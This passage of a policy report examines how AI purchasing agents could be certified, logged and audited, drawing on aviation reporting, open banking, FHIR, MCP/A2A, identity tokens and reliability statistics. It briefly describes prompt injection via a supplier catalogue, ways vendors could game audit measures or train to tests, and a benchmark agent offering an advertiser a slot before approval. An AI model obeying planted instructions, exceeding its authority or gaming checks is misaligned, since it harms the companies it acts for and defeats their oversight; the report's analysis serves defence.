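| System | Who reports | What it mainly captures | Who receives the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Aviation workers, voluntarily | Mistakes and near misses | NASA, which cannot punish anyone |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, mostly using news stories | Harm that became public | A non-profit that publishes the cases |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems and the most powerful models | Serious incidents | Authorities that can impose penalties |
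| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents | The state's emergency office |

The AI Act generally allows 15 days to report a serious incident involving a high-risk system, or 10 if someone has died. California also allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If an agent overspends by a few thousand dollars, the incident would not normally have to be reported under either law, and the press would not cover it. Yet the same fault could be present in thousands of other companies' agents.

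Someone could set up a version of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for agents fairly cheaply, with a neutral body to receive the reports. Immunity would be harder to copy, because the FAA offers it by waiving a penalty that pilots fear, and most vendors have no licence to lose. They are more afraid of lawsuits and how customers will react, so contracts would have to protect companies and employees who report promptly.

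### Certifying something that keeps changing

An AI agent's certificate may soon be out of date because the vendor can change the agent's model, tools or instructions every week, whereas an airline may fly the same aircraft design for decades.

One reply is to define in advance which changes require a new approval. Brundage and colleagues, who want audit conclusions to lapse when the conditions behind them change, acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change to an AI system should trigger a review. For the purchasing agent, the criteria might look like this:

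| Change | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|
| New colours on the approval screen | Record it |
| Reworded instructions | Repeat the automatic tests |
| New version of the model | Repeat the full set of behavioural tests |
| Power to make payments, or a higher spending limit | Get a new assessment of the whole system |

The MAX shows how a company might get around such a list. In 2013, Boeing employees discussed describing MCAS as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new could mean more certification work and pilot training. The triggers should therefore be facts a computer can check, like a new version number, rather than the vendor's opinion that a change is minor.

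The vendor also has to know about the change, so a certified agent would need a fixed model version or a contract requiring the developer to give notice of updates. Even then, the vendor may lack the evidence for a new assessment. The same problem arises in aviation when one company modifies another's aircraft. If the original manufacturer won't share its safety analysis, the company making the modification may have to redo the relevant parts of that analysis.

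Small changes can also add up without any of them triggering a review, which is a reason for findings to expire. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors examine a company's management once or twice a year, review new models when they are released, and use software to monitor continuously for changes in behaviour. AIUC-1's quarterly tests are a step in this direction, but an agent could change a dozen times between them.

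Vendors could reduce certification work by separating the parts that change quickly from those that don't. The program that checks each order against the current spending limit can stay the same when the model changes, so it could go through something close to aircraft certification. A new model would still need tests of whether it misleads suppliers or chooses bad products.

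## Interoperability: how competing firms came to share interfaces

A program that checks a purchasing agent's orders can keep working through many changes of model only if the software around it exchanges orders and limits in a stable format. Programmers call such a format an interface, or API. It defines how one program requests data or an action from another and what the reply looks like. Competing companies share some interfaces willingly but have resisted sharing others for years.

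### Why rivals cooperate or refuse

A common interface saves programmers work. If 30 agents each need to use 1,000 business programs, and every pair needs its own connector, programmers must write 30,000 connectors. If all the agents and programs support one interface, each needs only one connector, for a total of 1,030.

But a common interface can also make it easier for customers to leave. A bank that holds ten years of a shop's transactions can judge the shop's credit better than another lender, and it loses this advantage if the shop can send those records to other lenders. The largest companies usually have the most customers to lose, so they have the strongest reason to resist sharing one.

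Vendors of AI agents quickly adopted common ways of connecting to tools because an agent that can use more tools is easier to sell. A common format for reporting an agent's failures to auditors would do much less for sales. Opening up bank and medical records also did little for sales, and companies did it only after governments forced them to.

### Open banking in Britain

In August 2016, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that older and larger banks did not compete hard enough for customers, according to Open Banking Limited's *The OBIE marks completion of CMA open banking roadmap on fifth anniversary*. The following year it issued an order to nine banking providers. According to the CMA's *Roadmap Completion Decision*, they had to create and pay for a body to write common standards and publish them free of charge. The providers also had to build interfaces that followed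 these standards.

With a customer's consent, a budgeting app can now read their balance at any of the nine banks, and a shop can take payment straight from their account without a card. A separate law gives regulated companies a right of access, so banks cannot choose which competitors to serve.

The new body, now called Open Banking Limited, provides software that sends test requests to a bank's interface and compares the replies with the standard. Other tests cover security. The body also monitors live interfaces, since a bank could pass the tests and then run a slow or unreliable service. An independent trustee chaired the body, proposed the timetable and checked whether the banks kept to it.

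The nine banks often missed their deadlines. In 2022 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) set deadlines of July and September for their last three requirements. One was to support a type of payment that lets a customer authorise a company to move money repeatedly between the customer's own accounts, within limits the customer sets. Six banks had finished by January 2023. In June 2023 the CMA wrote to Bank of Ireland about its "breach", according to the CMA's *Retail banking market investigation*. Bank of Ireland and Allied Irish Bank did not finish until 2024, and the CMA confirmed in September 2024 that all nine banks had finished.

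Open banking services had more than 6 million users in June 2022 and 11.7 million by early 2025, according to FF News' *Open Banking Limited (OBL) Celebrates the Seventh Anniversary of PSD2*. Open Banking Limited's *About us* now lists more than 18 million. These numbers are probably too high because a person with accounts at several banks can be counted more than once, as The Payments Association's *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026* explains.

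Payments are a better measure. They rose from 22.1 million a month in early 2025 to 40.16 million in June 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK Open Banking passes billion payments & 100bn API calls*). The interfaces were available 99.80% of the time, which means nearly an hour and a half of downtime a month.

Open banking had problems besides delays. The trustee had a great deal of power, and one trustee resigned in 2021 after an independent investigation criticised how the body was run. The CMA had also designed the body to deliver a temporary remedy, which critics in EMEA Finance's *A fresh start for Open Banking in the UK* describe as a weakness. The nine banks pay for a system that helps their competitors, so they have little reason to improve it beyond what the order requires. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, wants to make open banking commercially sustainable but needs new legal powers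 to write the rules.

### American health records and FHIR

Under a 2009 law, the US government began paying hospitals and doctors in 2011 to use electronic records, but their systems often could not exchange data. Congress blamed restrictive contracts, proprietary interfaces, high fees and deliberate delays, according to Alston & Bird's *Information Blocking Enforcement Enters a New Phase* (2026). In 2016 Congress banned "information blocking", meaning practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. The ban applies to healthcare providers, developers of certified software and the networks that exchange records, with exceptions for purposes such as privacy and security.

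The government also needed a common format and chose Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard written by HL7, a private standards body. FHIR divides a medical record into pieces such as a prescription or a test result, each with defined fields. An app can request a patient's prescriptions from any system that follows the standard and receive them in the same structure.

ONC, the health department's technology office, issued rules in 2020 that made FHIR interfaces a condition of certification, with a deadline at the end of 2022. Epic, one of the largest sellers of hospital record systems, had urged hospitals to oppose the rules, warning that apps might misuse patients' data. The concern was reasonable, because American medical privacy law often does not cover an app that a patient chooses, but Epic also had a commercial interest in keeping its customers.

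A developer must pass tests of its interface to get certified. One testing program, Inferno, acts as a patient's app would, requesting permission and then records, and checks whether the replies follow FHIR. The 2020 rules also required developers to test their products in real hospitals and clinics and publish the results. Certification is voluntary, but some federal and state programmes require certified products, according to Healthcare Dive, so customers can lose money if their developer loses its certificate.

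Developers and networks that block information have also faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation since September 2023, and hospitals that do so can lose part of their Medicare payment increases. HHS-OIG's *Information Blocking* explains that the inspector general's office starts with a complaint, decides whether it is serious enough to investigate, and discusses its findings with the accused company before demanding a penalty. The company can then appeal.

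The complaints process opened in 2021 and had received nearly 1,600 complaints by February 2026, but there had been no enforcement, according to Mondaq's *The wait is over*. That month, ONC announced its first letters telling developers that their products might break the rules. The letters can lead to the loss of a certificate, but they are not fines.

By 2021, 96% of American general hospitals had certified record systems, so the FHIR requirement reached nearly all of them through their suppliers. A national exchange framework had carried almost 500 million records by February 2026, but much of that exchange relies on older document formats, so the total is a poor measure of FHIR's use. Fewer regional exchanges now report information blocking, though some companies may still do it frequently (Olsen, 2026, *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking*).

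ONC lost its funding from 1 October to 12 November 2025, which cut developers off from testing tools and support. ASTP/ONC then relaxed deadlines due on 1 January (*Enforcement Discretion Notices*, 2025). Any public tests for AI agents would need funding that survives a budget dispute, or vendors could miss deadlines through no fault of their own.

The number of certification criteria had also grown. In October 2026, ONC removed 14 of 60 and revised seven, changes it expects to save $1.5 billion (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It had proposed a much larger overhaul in December 2025 (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*), and it postponed decisions on information blocking.

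| | UK open banking | US health records |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Nine named banks | Developers that wanted certification |
| Who wrote the standard | A body the banks paid for | HL7, a private standards body |
| How officials find failures | Continuous monitoring | Certification tests and complaints |
| Main weakness | Late banks and no lasting source of funds | Years without penalties |

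Too many vendors sell AI agents for a regulator to name each one in an order, so certification is the more practical model. But a public body could copy Britain's continuous monitoring, because software can check thousands of interfaces as easily as nine.

### What MCP and A2A carry

According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications to outside systems. A purchasing agent could use it, for example, to check whether a supplier has ten servers in stock.

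1. The agent's software asks the supplier's catalogue which tools it offers. The catalogue returns a list, with a description of each tool and the information it needs.
2. The software shows the list to the model, which picks a tool for checking stock and supplies the product number.
3. The software sends the request, with proof of permission if the catalogue requires it.
4. The catalogue looks up the stock and replies.
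5. The software passes the reply to the model, which decides what to do next.

The software normally waits for the reply before continuing. A newer extension lets it check back later on long jobs, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Handle Long-Running MCP Tool Calls with the Tasks Extension*.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in 2025, lets one agent hand work to another. For example, a purchasing agent can ask a supplier's agent for a quote. The supplier's agent publishes a "card" that describes what it can do and how to contact it, and the purchasing agent reads the card before sending its request. The supplier's agent then gives the job a number, reports its progress, asks for any missing details and returns the quote.

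MCP and A2A both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. MCP was a founding project (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that A2A joined in August 2026 with the backing of more than 150 organisations. The Agentic AI Foundation's top-tier members include Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (DBTA, *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*).

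The Agentic AI Foundation credits its neutral governance for letting OpenAI and Anthropic work together on an MCP extension for interactive screens. Neutral ownership probably helped, since a company takes a risk when it builds on a protocol its competitor controls. But the extension also made both companies' products more useful, so their collaboration is weak evidence that they would agree on something that exposes their failures.

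MCP is spreading and changing quickly. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that developers download MCP's main software kits almost half a billion times a month, although many downloads are probably automatic. The July version removed sessions, which had linked a series of requests between the same two programs. Each request is now independent, which makes it easier to spread work across many computers, but a company that wants to reconstruct a negotiation has to attach its own reference number to the requests.

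*MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) argues that the new version of MCP moves responsibility for enforcing security from the protocol to the companies that use it. Two agents that both support MCP could then have very different protections. The first official MCP certification, which the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) launched in September, tests people's knowledge of the protocol, so it does not help a buyer tell such agents apart.

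An auditor investigating the bad server order could use MCP and A2A messages to learn what the agent asked for and what it received, but would need other sources for several important facts.

| Missing fact | Where the auditor would look |
|---|---|
| The spending limit when the agent accepted the offer | The company's access system |
| The model version and the agent's instructions | The vendor's and developer's records |
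| Whether a person approved the order | The company's approval software |
| Whether the supplier's reply was true | The supplier's stock records |
| Anything the agent bought through an ordinary website | Bank and browser records |

Companies can add some of these facts to their messages, but the protocols do not require it. One vendor might therefore record the limit before each purchase and another only once a day.

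### Showing who an agent acts for

A supplier that receives an order from an agent needs to know which agent sent it, which company the agent represents and how much the agent may spend. Under existing security standards, the agent can provide this information in a signed digital pass called a token, which is more reliable than an unsigned statement that an impostor could also make.

Suppose the manager allows the purchasing agent to buy servers for up to $10,000. The company's access system checks the manager's login and the agent's own cryptographic key, and then issues a token like this:

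| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Authorised by | The purchasing manager, with the company's Legal Entity Identifier |
| Agent | Purchasing agent, version 4.2 |
| Valid at | The server marketplace |
| Permission | One order for servers, up to $10,000 |
| Expires | 14:10:00 |

The agent sends the token with its order and uses its private key to prove that the token belongs to it. The marketplace checks the company's signature, the expiry time and the price. If someone changes $10,000 to $20,000 in the token, the signature no longer matches. The marketplace and the company both record the token's number, so an auditor can match their logs.

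A token can still be out of date. If the company issued one for $20,000 at 14:04 and the manager lowered the limit at 14:05, the marketplace would accept the old limit until the token expired. With a five-minute token, that would be only four more minutes, but a token that lasted a week could allow the original bad order to happen again. The marketplace could instead ask the company's system to confirm each large order, but then it could not accept large orders while that system was down.

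Tokens also do not track an agent's total spending across marketplaces. An agent with a $10,000 token for each of two marketplaces could spend $20,000 in total, so the company still needs its own check of outstanding orders.

Delegation makes the records longer. If the purchasing agent starts a helper to buy a $500 cable, the helper needs a token that names the manager, the purchasing agent and the helper. Each delegation should only be able to reduce the authority. An extension to OAuth, a widely used standard for granting limited access, can record this chain. The marketplace decides what to allow based on the original authoriser and the current agent. The token lists the earlier agents mainly for information, but an auditor would need them to trace a bad instruction to its source.

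British banks already enforce something similar for one type of recurring payment, which several of them were late to introduce. The customer sets limits in advance, and the bank checks each payment against them. The company requesting the payments cannot raise the limits.

A valid token cannot show that the agent is doing what the manager wanted. If a supplier hides an instruction in its catalogue and the agent obeys it, the agent will present a valid token for the wrong purchase.

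### NIST, the FCA and the protocol's maintainers

In February 2026, NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which encourages shared standards and protocols and includes research into agents' security and identity. It began by asking for advice on security and identity, and planned to hold meetings, starting in April, about barriers to adoption in particular industries. NIST's work is not binding, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST frameworks often influence what customers and regulators demand.

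The most concrete proposal so far is a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The plan is to build a working example in a NIST laboratory from commercial products and existing standards, including MCP and OAuth, and then publish a practical guide. The draft leaves many of the hardest points as open questions, such as how to make an agent's log tamper-proof and how to link each action to a person who cannot later deny authorising it.

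The first project would cover agents inside an organisation and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. That is a sensible place to start, because a company controls its own access systems. The project would help the server buyer restrict its own agent, but not verify the supplier's.

NIST received more than 600 formal responses to the draft. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a talk on 10 November, still describes the laboratory project as planned. MCP went through its largest revision while NIST was considering the comments, and its maintainers have made agent identity a priority for future versions (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *The New MCP Roadmap*). If NIST takes much longer, its guide may describe choices that the protocol's maintainers have already made.

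In Britain, the FCA's *The Mills Review*, published in July 2026, warns that harm could spread across the financial system as people and firms delegate more to AI. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the review finds that Britain has no official definition of agent identity and that companies are developing separate ways to verify agents for particular uses, such as shopping. It also raises the concern that these methods will not work together. The FCA now plans a framework covering agents' identity, authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

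### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that governments should mostly leave rules for AI to private standards bodies, where companies, researchers and other interested parties work towards a consensus and adoption is voluntary. They do not claim this is ideal. An ideal system would be expert, democratic, quick to change and cheap to enforce, but these goals conflict. Public consultation, for instance, slows change. Mueller and Yoo therefore compare private standards with government regulation as it exists in practice.

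Supporters of private standards argue that they draw on the knowledge of people who build the technology, can change without new legislation and can apply in many countries at once. They also argue that competing standards can run side by side, so users can find out which works best.

MCP went from one company's project to an industry standard in about a year, and no legislature could have revised it as quickly. But setting standards outside a legislature can also be slow, depending on who has to agree. European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline for the standards meant to support the EU's AI Act, and the AICPA will take more than a decade to replace its SOC 2 criteria.

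Dominant companies can also manipulate a consensus process to protect themselves. In 1980, American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to stop a fire-safety association from approving plastic ones. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, which rejected the plastic pipes by 394 votes to 390. Large AI companies could influence standards without recruiting voters, because they already employ many of the engineers with the time and knowledge to write the rules.

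The public mostly doesn't take part in setting standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many internet standards, lets anyone join its discussions by email, but few job applicants or small suppliers could follow years of technical debate about agents, even if the result affected them. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge the risks of industry capture and a "democratic deficit", and believe that better-designed standards bodies and government support can reduce them. Governments could, for example, pay consumer groups to take part.

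A harder problem for Mueller and Yoo's argument is that adoption is voluntary, and many vendors will ignore a standard that makes failures easier to find. They mostly compare private standards with traditional regulation, and say they do not have room to examine every combination of the two. In two such combinations, FHIR and open banking, private bodies wrote the technical details and a public authority made companies use them. For audit logs, this approach looks more promising than relying on voluntary adoption or asking a legislature to define the fields.

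### When cooperation breaks competition law

The CMA ordered Britain's banks to work together. Companies that cooperate without such an order can face lawsuits, especially in the United States. American courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal, whatever the reason for it. They are more lenient towards technical standards, weighing the benefits against any harm to competition.

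This leniency has limits. When a plastic-pipe maker sued over the fire-safety association's vote, the Supreme Court refused in 1988 to give the steel-pipe maker immunity. Standards bodies that register with the government are exempt from triple damages under a 2004 law, but the companies that take part in them are not.

In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Similar public statements are weak evidence, because the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to present facts that suggest an actual agreement. If the subscribers could prove one, however, a joint slowdown would resemble a limit on output much more than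 a technical standard does.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

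Guidance would be easier to revise than a law and harder for companies to use as cover for fixing prices. The Justice Department can already tell companies whether it intends to challenge a proposed plan, but its answer does not stop customers from suing, as the chatbot subscribers did. A narrow law could protect companies from such suits only for published safety standards that any vendor may help write, and exclude agreements on prices or release dates.

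Most of the cooperation needed to audit agents should carry little legal risk, even without a new law. Vendors can agree that every log will record the spending limit and model version, and still compete on everything else. The risk rises when they agree to exclude someone. Browser makers reduce that risk by deciding separately which certificate authorities to trust. A joint decision by Amazon, Google and Microsoft to keep uncertified agents off their cloud platforms would be much harder to defend, because all three sell agents of their own.

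## What an audit of AI agents would have to measure

Vendors can agree to log an agent's spending limit and model version at little legal risk. An auditor then has to turn those logs into figures that a second auditor would also reach. Most existing measures cover only the model. Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which about 57% of the measures for responsible AI applied to the model and only 3% to the full system. A test of the model alone would have missed the fault that caused the bad server order.

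### Eight measures and how to game them

| Measure | Definition | Where the data comes from | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents inventoried | Agents on the company's list ÷ all its agents | The list, login records, cloud bills | Count ten helper agents as one |
| Permissions | Permissions used ÷ permissions granted | Access system, logs | Bundle many permissions into one |
| Audit trail | Actions with a complete log entry ÷ all actions | Logs, bank and supplier records | Define "complete" loosely |
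| Consistency | Share of tasks that succeed on every try | Repeated tests | Pick easy tasks, or retry in secret |
| Harm | Harmful or unauthorised actions per 1,000 orders | Logs, complaints, graders | Split each order into several small ones |
| Human interventions | Times a person blocks or corrects the agent, per 1,000 orders | Approval software | Press staff to approve everything |
| Time to detect and stop | Start of a fault to the alert, and alert to the last bad action | Drills, incident records | Warn staff about the drill |
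| Changes since the last test | Changes to the model, instructions, tools or permissions | Version records | Change something without a new version number |

The first measure requires estimating how many agents are missing from the list. Suppose the company has listed 40 agents. The auditor searches the login records without looking at the list and finds 30 agents, 24 of them listed. The list seems to cover 24 ÷ 30 = 80% of the company's agents, which suggests a total of 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if the list and the search tend to miss the same agents, which could easily happen. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 products they studied made their web traffic look like that of a person using Chrome, and only seven published stable details that a website could use to recognise them.

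A low ratio of used to granted permissions means the agent has powers it does not need. If the purchasing agent has 24 permissions and used nine in three months, the other 15 mostly help anyone who hijacks it. The company should still check before removing them, because an agent may need a permission only once a year, such as the one for canceling an order.

An auditor can find missing log entries by checking that each bank payment has an entry in the log, as a financial auditor checks delivery notes against the accounts. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists what a useful log would connect to each task, including the system's configuration, the tools it used, the permissions it checked, any human intervention and the outcome.

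Human interventions are harder to interpret. A fall from 50 to 10 per 1,000 orders could mean that the agent has improved, or that tired staff have started approving everything. The auditor can find out which by adding 20 bad orders to the queue and counting how many the staff catch.

The time of the last bad action matters more than the time of the alert, because an agent keeps working until someone stops it. Suppose a faulty agent places 30 orders an hour. If the company takes two hours to notice and another ten minutes to stop it, the agent will have placed 65 orders. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products. Four others could run by themselves but had no documented way to do this, and on some business platforms users could only stop every agent at once.

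### Getting the same result every time

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that all k tries succeed is:

p^k

An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of succeeding 20 times in a row. A company that uses it to place 20 similar orders a week would have an error-free week only about one time in three.

The formula gives the wrong answer when tasks differ in difficulty and p is their average success rate. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 tries at each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of tries. If every task had been equally hard, it would have had about a 0.03% chance (0.665^20) of completing any given task 20 times in a row. It actually completed 241 tasks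 (47.5%) on every try and 106 on none. This helps a deployer who can tell the two groups apart and give the agent only the first.

Another model in the study, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded on 51.7% of tries. It completed 89% of tasks at least once in 20 tries, more than Claude Opus 5's 79%, but completed only 11% all 20 times. A vendor who shows customers the best of 20 tries could therefore make the much less dependable model look better. *Bank-World* (2026) found a similar reversal on 25 banking tasks with eight tries each. Grok completed 22 tasks at least once but none all eight times, while OpenAI's Sol completed 14 at least once and five all eight times.

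Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times each. Their score for consistency on a task is:

(2p − 1)²

The score is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate across repeated runs. An agent that succeeds on four of five runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. But an agent that fails every time scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so the score is useless to a buyer without the success rate.

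Rabanser and colleagues found that, over two years of releases, the models they tested became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Most coped well when the researchers made tools fail, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. The study used only one agent design for each set of tasks, so better software around the same models might have given steadier results.

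Newer models have the same problem. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a working day in a simulated organisation, with other AI agents playing their colleagues. The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's Astra 6.2, completed 68% of the 100 tasks on a single run. It completed 84% at least once in three runs, but only 50% all three times.

One of these tasks resembles the bad server order. The agent played a television programming director who had to move an advertiser's show. In two of the three runs, it offered the advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved one. The advertiser treated the slot as available, and a later correction could not undo the offer.

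Agents in the study passed 93% of the checks on technical work but only 61% of those on discretion and fairness. The average agent did no better on discretion than professionals who worked through the same days, so people find this hard too. Longer reasoning reduced the models' failures to act by 30%, but their failures to hold back by only 10%. A vendor's general test scores are therefore weak evidence that its agent will stay within its authority, and an audit should test that separately.

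### How much a clean test proves

Suppose an agent passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − q)^n. The auditor finds the largest failure rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. After 30,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 ÷ 30,000, or 1 in 10,000. That sounds safe, but agents that take a million actions a day could still fail 100 times a day:

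1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100

The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that. The auditor would need three million tests without a failure to support a claim of at most one failure a day.

A single failure in the 30,000 tests would raise the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, or 1 in 6,300. A laboratory that quietly discards one failed run as a "technical problem" can therefore lower the reported bound considerably. Auditors should publish the number of tests, the number of failures and the reason for each excluded run.

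*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how often a short test would miss a fault. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, a test with 520 prompts has a 59% chance of finding nothing. If it gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100, that chance falls to 0.5%. Tests of ordinary size are therefore good at ruling out common faults but provide little evidence about rare ones.

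Near-duplicate tests add less evidence than their number suggests. If testers write 3,000 scenarios and make ten versions of each, an agent that passes one version will probably pass the others. Statisticians adjust for this with the correlation r between results in the same group of m tests:

effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With ten versions of each scenario and a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 tests are worth about 15,800 independent ones, so the bound rises to roughly 1 in 5,300.

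Testers can get more evidence from fewer tests by looking for a particular fault. They could plant the stale spending limit in one copy of the purchasing agent to learn how often their test catches it. Suppose the test flags a faulty agent 90% of the time and wrongly flags a sound one 10% of the time. A sound agent is then nine times as likely to pass as a faulty one, so a single clean result cuts the odds of the fault by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a general test of a model that might do harm once in 1,000 prompts would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence.

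But a clean result is evidence only about the fault the testers had in mind. Kaur also warns against counting every attempt in a long attack as a separate test. An expert's 100 tricks count as one test if each is based on the response to the last.

### Agents that share a model fail together

The rule of three assumes that one failure does not make another more likely. Agents on the same model can share a fault, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warned. Suppose many companies' agents together take a million actions a day and fail once in 10,000 actions on average. If the failures are independent, there will be 80 to 120 failures on most days. If the agents share a model, there could be none for 299 days and 30,000 on the day of a bad update. The average is the same in both cases, but the second could overwhelm a marketplace's dispute process.

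A shared model also weakens one agent's checks on another. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a study of agents that vote on an answer, treats part of each agent's failures as having a common cause. Applying this idea to two agents that each miss 1 in 100 bad orders, and assuming that half of their misses have a common cause, gives:

0.01 × 0.5 + (0.01 × 0.5)² ≈ 0.005, or 1 in 200

That is 50 times the rate for independent agents.

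The real overlap between agents' failures may be more than half. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same small Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. For independent agents with similar failure rates, that share would have been less than a quarter. Some of the overlap must come from the first agent passing its mistakes to the second.

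Switching the second agent to a different model reduced the association between the two agents' failures. Choosing that model from a different developer did not reliably reduce it further. These small models failed more than a third of the time, so the 90% figure may not apply to the best agents.

The formula for near-duplicate tests also applies to agents. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the correlation between AI forecasters' errors was 0.68 when they used the same model and 0.40 when they used different models.

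Same model: 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

Different models: 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.40) ≈ 2.2

Ten forecasters on one model were therefore worth about 1.4 independent ones, and using different models raised this only to 2.2.

Better models may make shared errors more likely. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that errors were more closely correlated among strong models from different companies than among weak models from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting developers can overstate how varied a set of models is. An auditor should therefore give both agents the same bad orders and count how many both miss, even if the vendor says the agents use models from different developers.

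### Rates with the same denominator

A vendor with more customers will usually have more failures, so buyers need failure rates rather than totals. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with driverless cars tested on California's roads from December 2017 to November 2019. The companies had to report every time a car left self-driving mode, which is called a disengagement.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
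|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |

Waymo had the most disengagements because its cars drove much further, but it had the lowest rate per mile. The rate is still an imperfect measure of safety, because a disengagement is not a crash and a car can do something dangerous without leaving self-driving mode.

Miles are an obvious denominator for car safety rates, but agents have several possible denominators, and the choice can change which vendor looks safer. In this invented example, vendor B's agent makes far more tool calls per order.

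| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | 20 | 15 |
| Orders | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Tool calls | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Unauthorised actions per 1,000 orders | 2 | 3 |
| Unauthorised actions per 100,000 tool calls | 4 | 1.5 |

Vendor B has a lower rate per tool call only because its agent makes more tool calls per order. A buyer wants orders, so the rate per order is more useful. A vendor could lower that rate by splitting orders, so a standard could also require the rate per $1 million spent, which splitting would not lower.

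Failure rates are hard to compare across vendors because their customers use agents for different tasks. An agent that reorders printer paper should fail less often than one that negotiates for servers, even if both are equally good. Auditors could report failure rates separately for each type of purchase, or give every agent the same set of test purchases.

A small change in a rate may not reflect a real trend. Waymo's disengagements per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied more than chance alone would explain. After accounting for that extra variation, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the trend from no change. A vendor that advertises a 2% monthly improvement should have to report the uncertainty in that figure too.

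No public collection of agent failures yet supports calculations like these. Existing incident databases help people find similar cases, but they do not record how much each agent was used. Pan and colleagues want a repository that records each failure along with how much the agent was used, the software versions and the tools involved.

### Tests that differ from real use

A precise failure rate is misleading if the tests are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a popular customer-service test because other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the remaining 24. Removing the faulty tasks raised the models' measured accuracy considerably. Barres and colleagues tried to avoid such errors by having 54 professionals do the same simulated work.

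Test tasks may also be unlike real ones. Kaur compared two popular collections of harmful requests with 9,089 questions from real users. The test requests were about three times as similar to one another as they were to the real questions. We would expect this if the test requests imitate those of attackers, and Kaur had no large public collection of real attacks for comparison. But the server buyer cannot predict from a clean result on such tests how the agent will handle an ordinary negotiation.

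Vendors will also train their agents to pass a test once they know what is in it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which six AI companies competed for test scores, investment and customers. Keeping the tests secret narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. A simulation cannot prove that real companies would behave this way, but secret tests are a sensible precaution. Auditors should still compare the scores with what happens to customers' orders.

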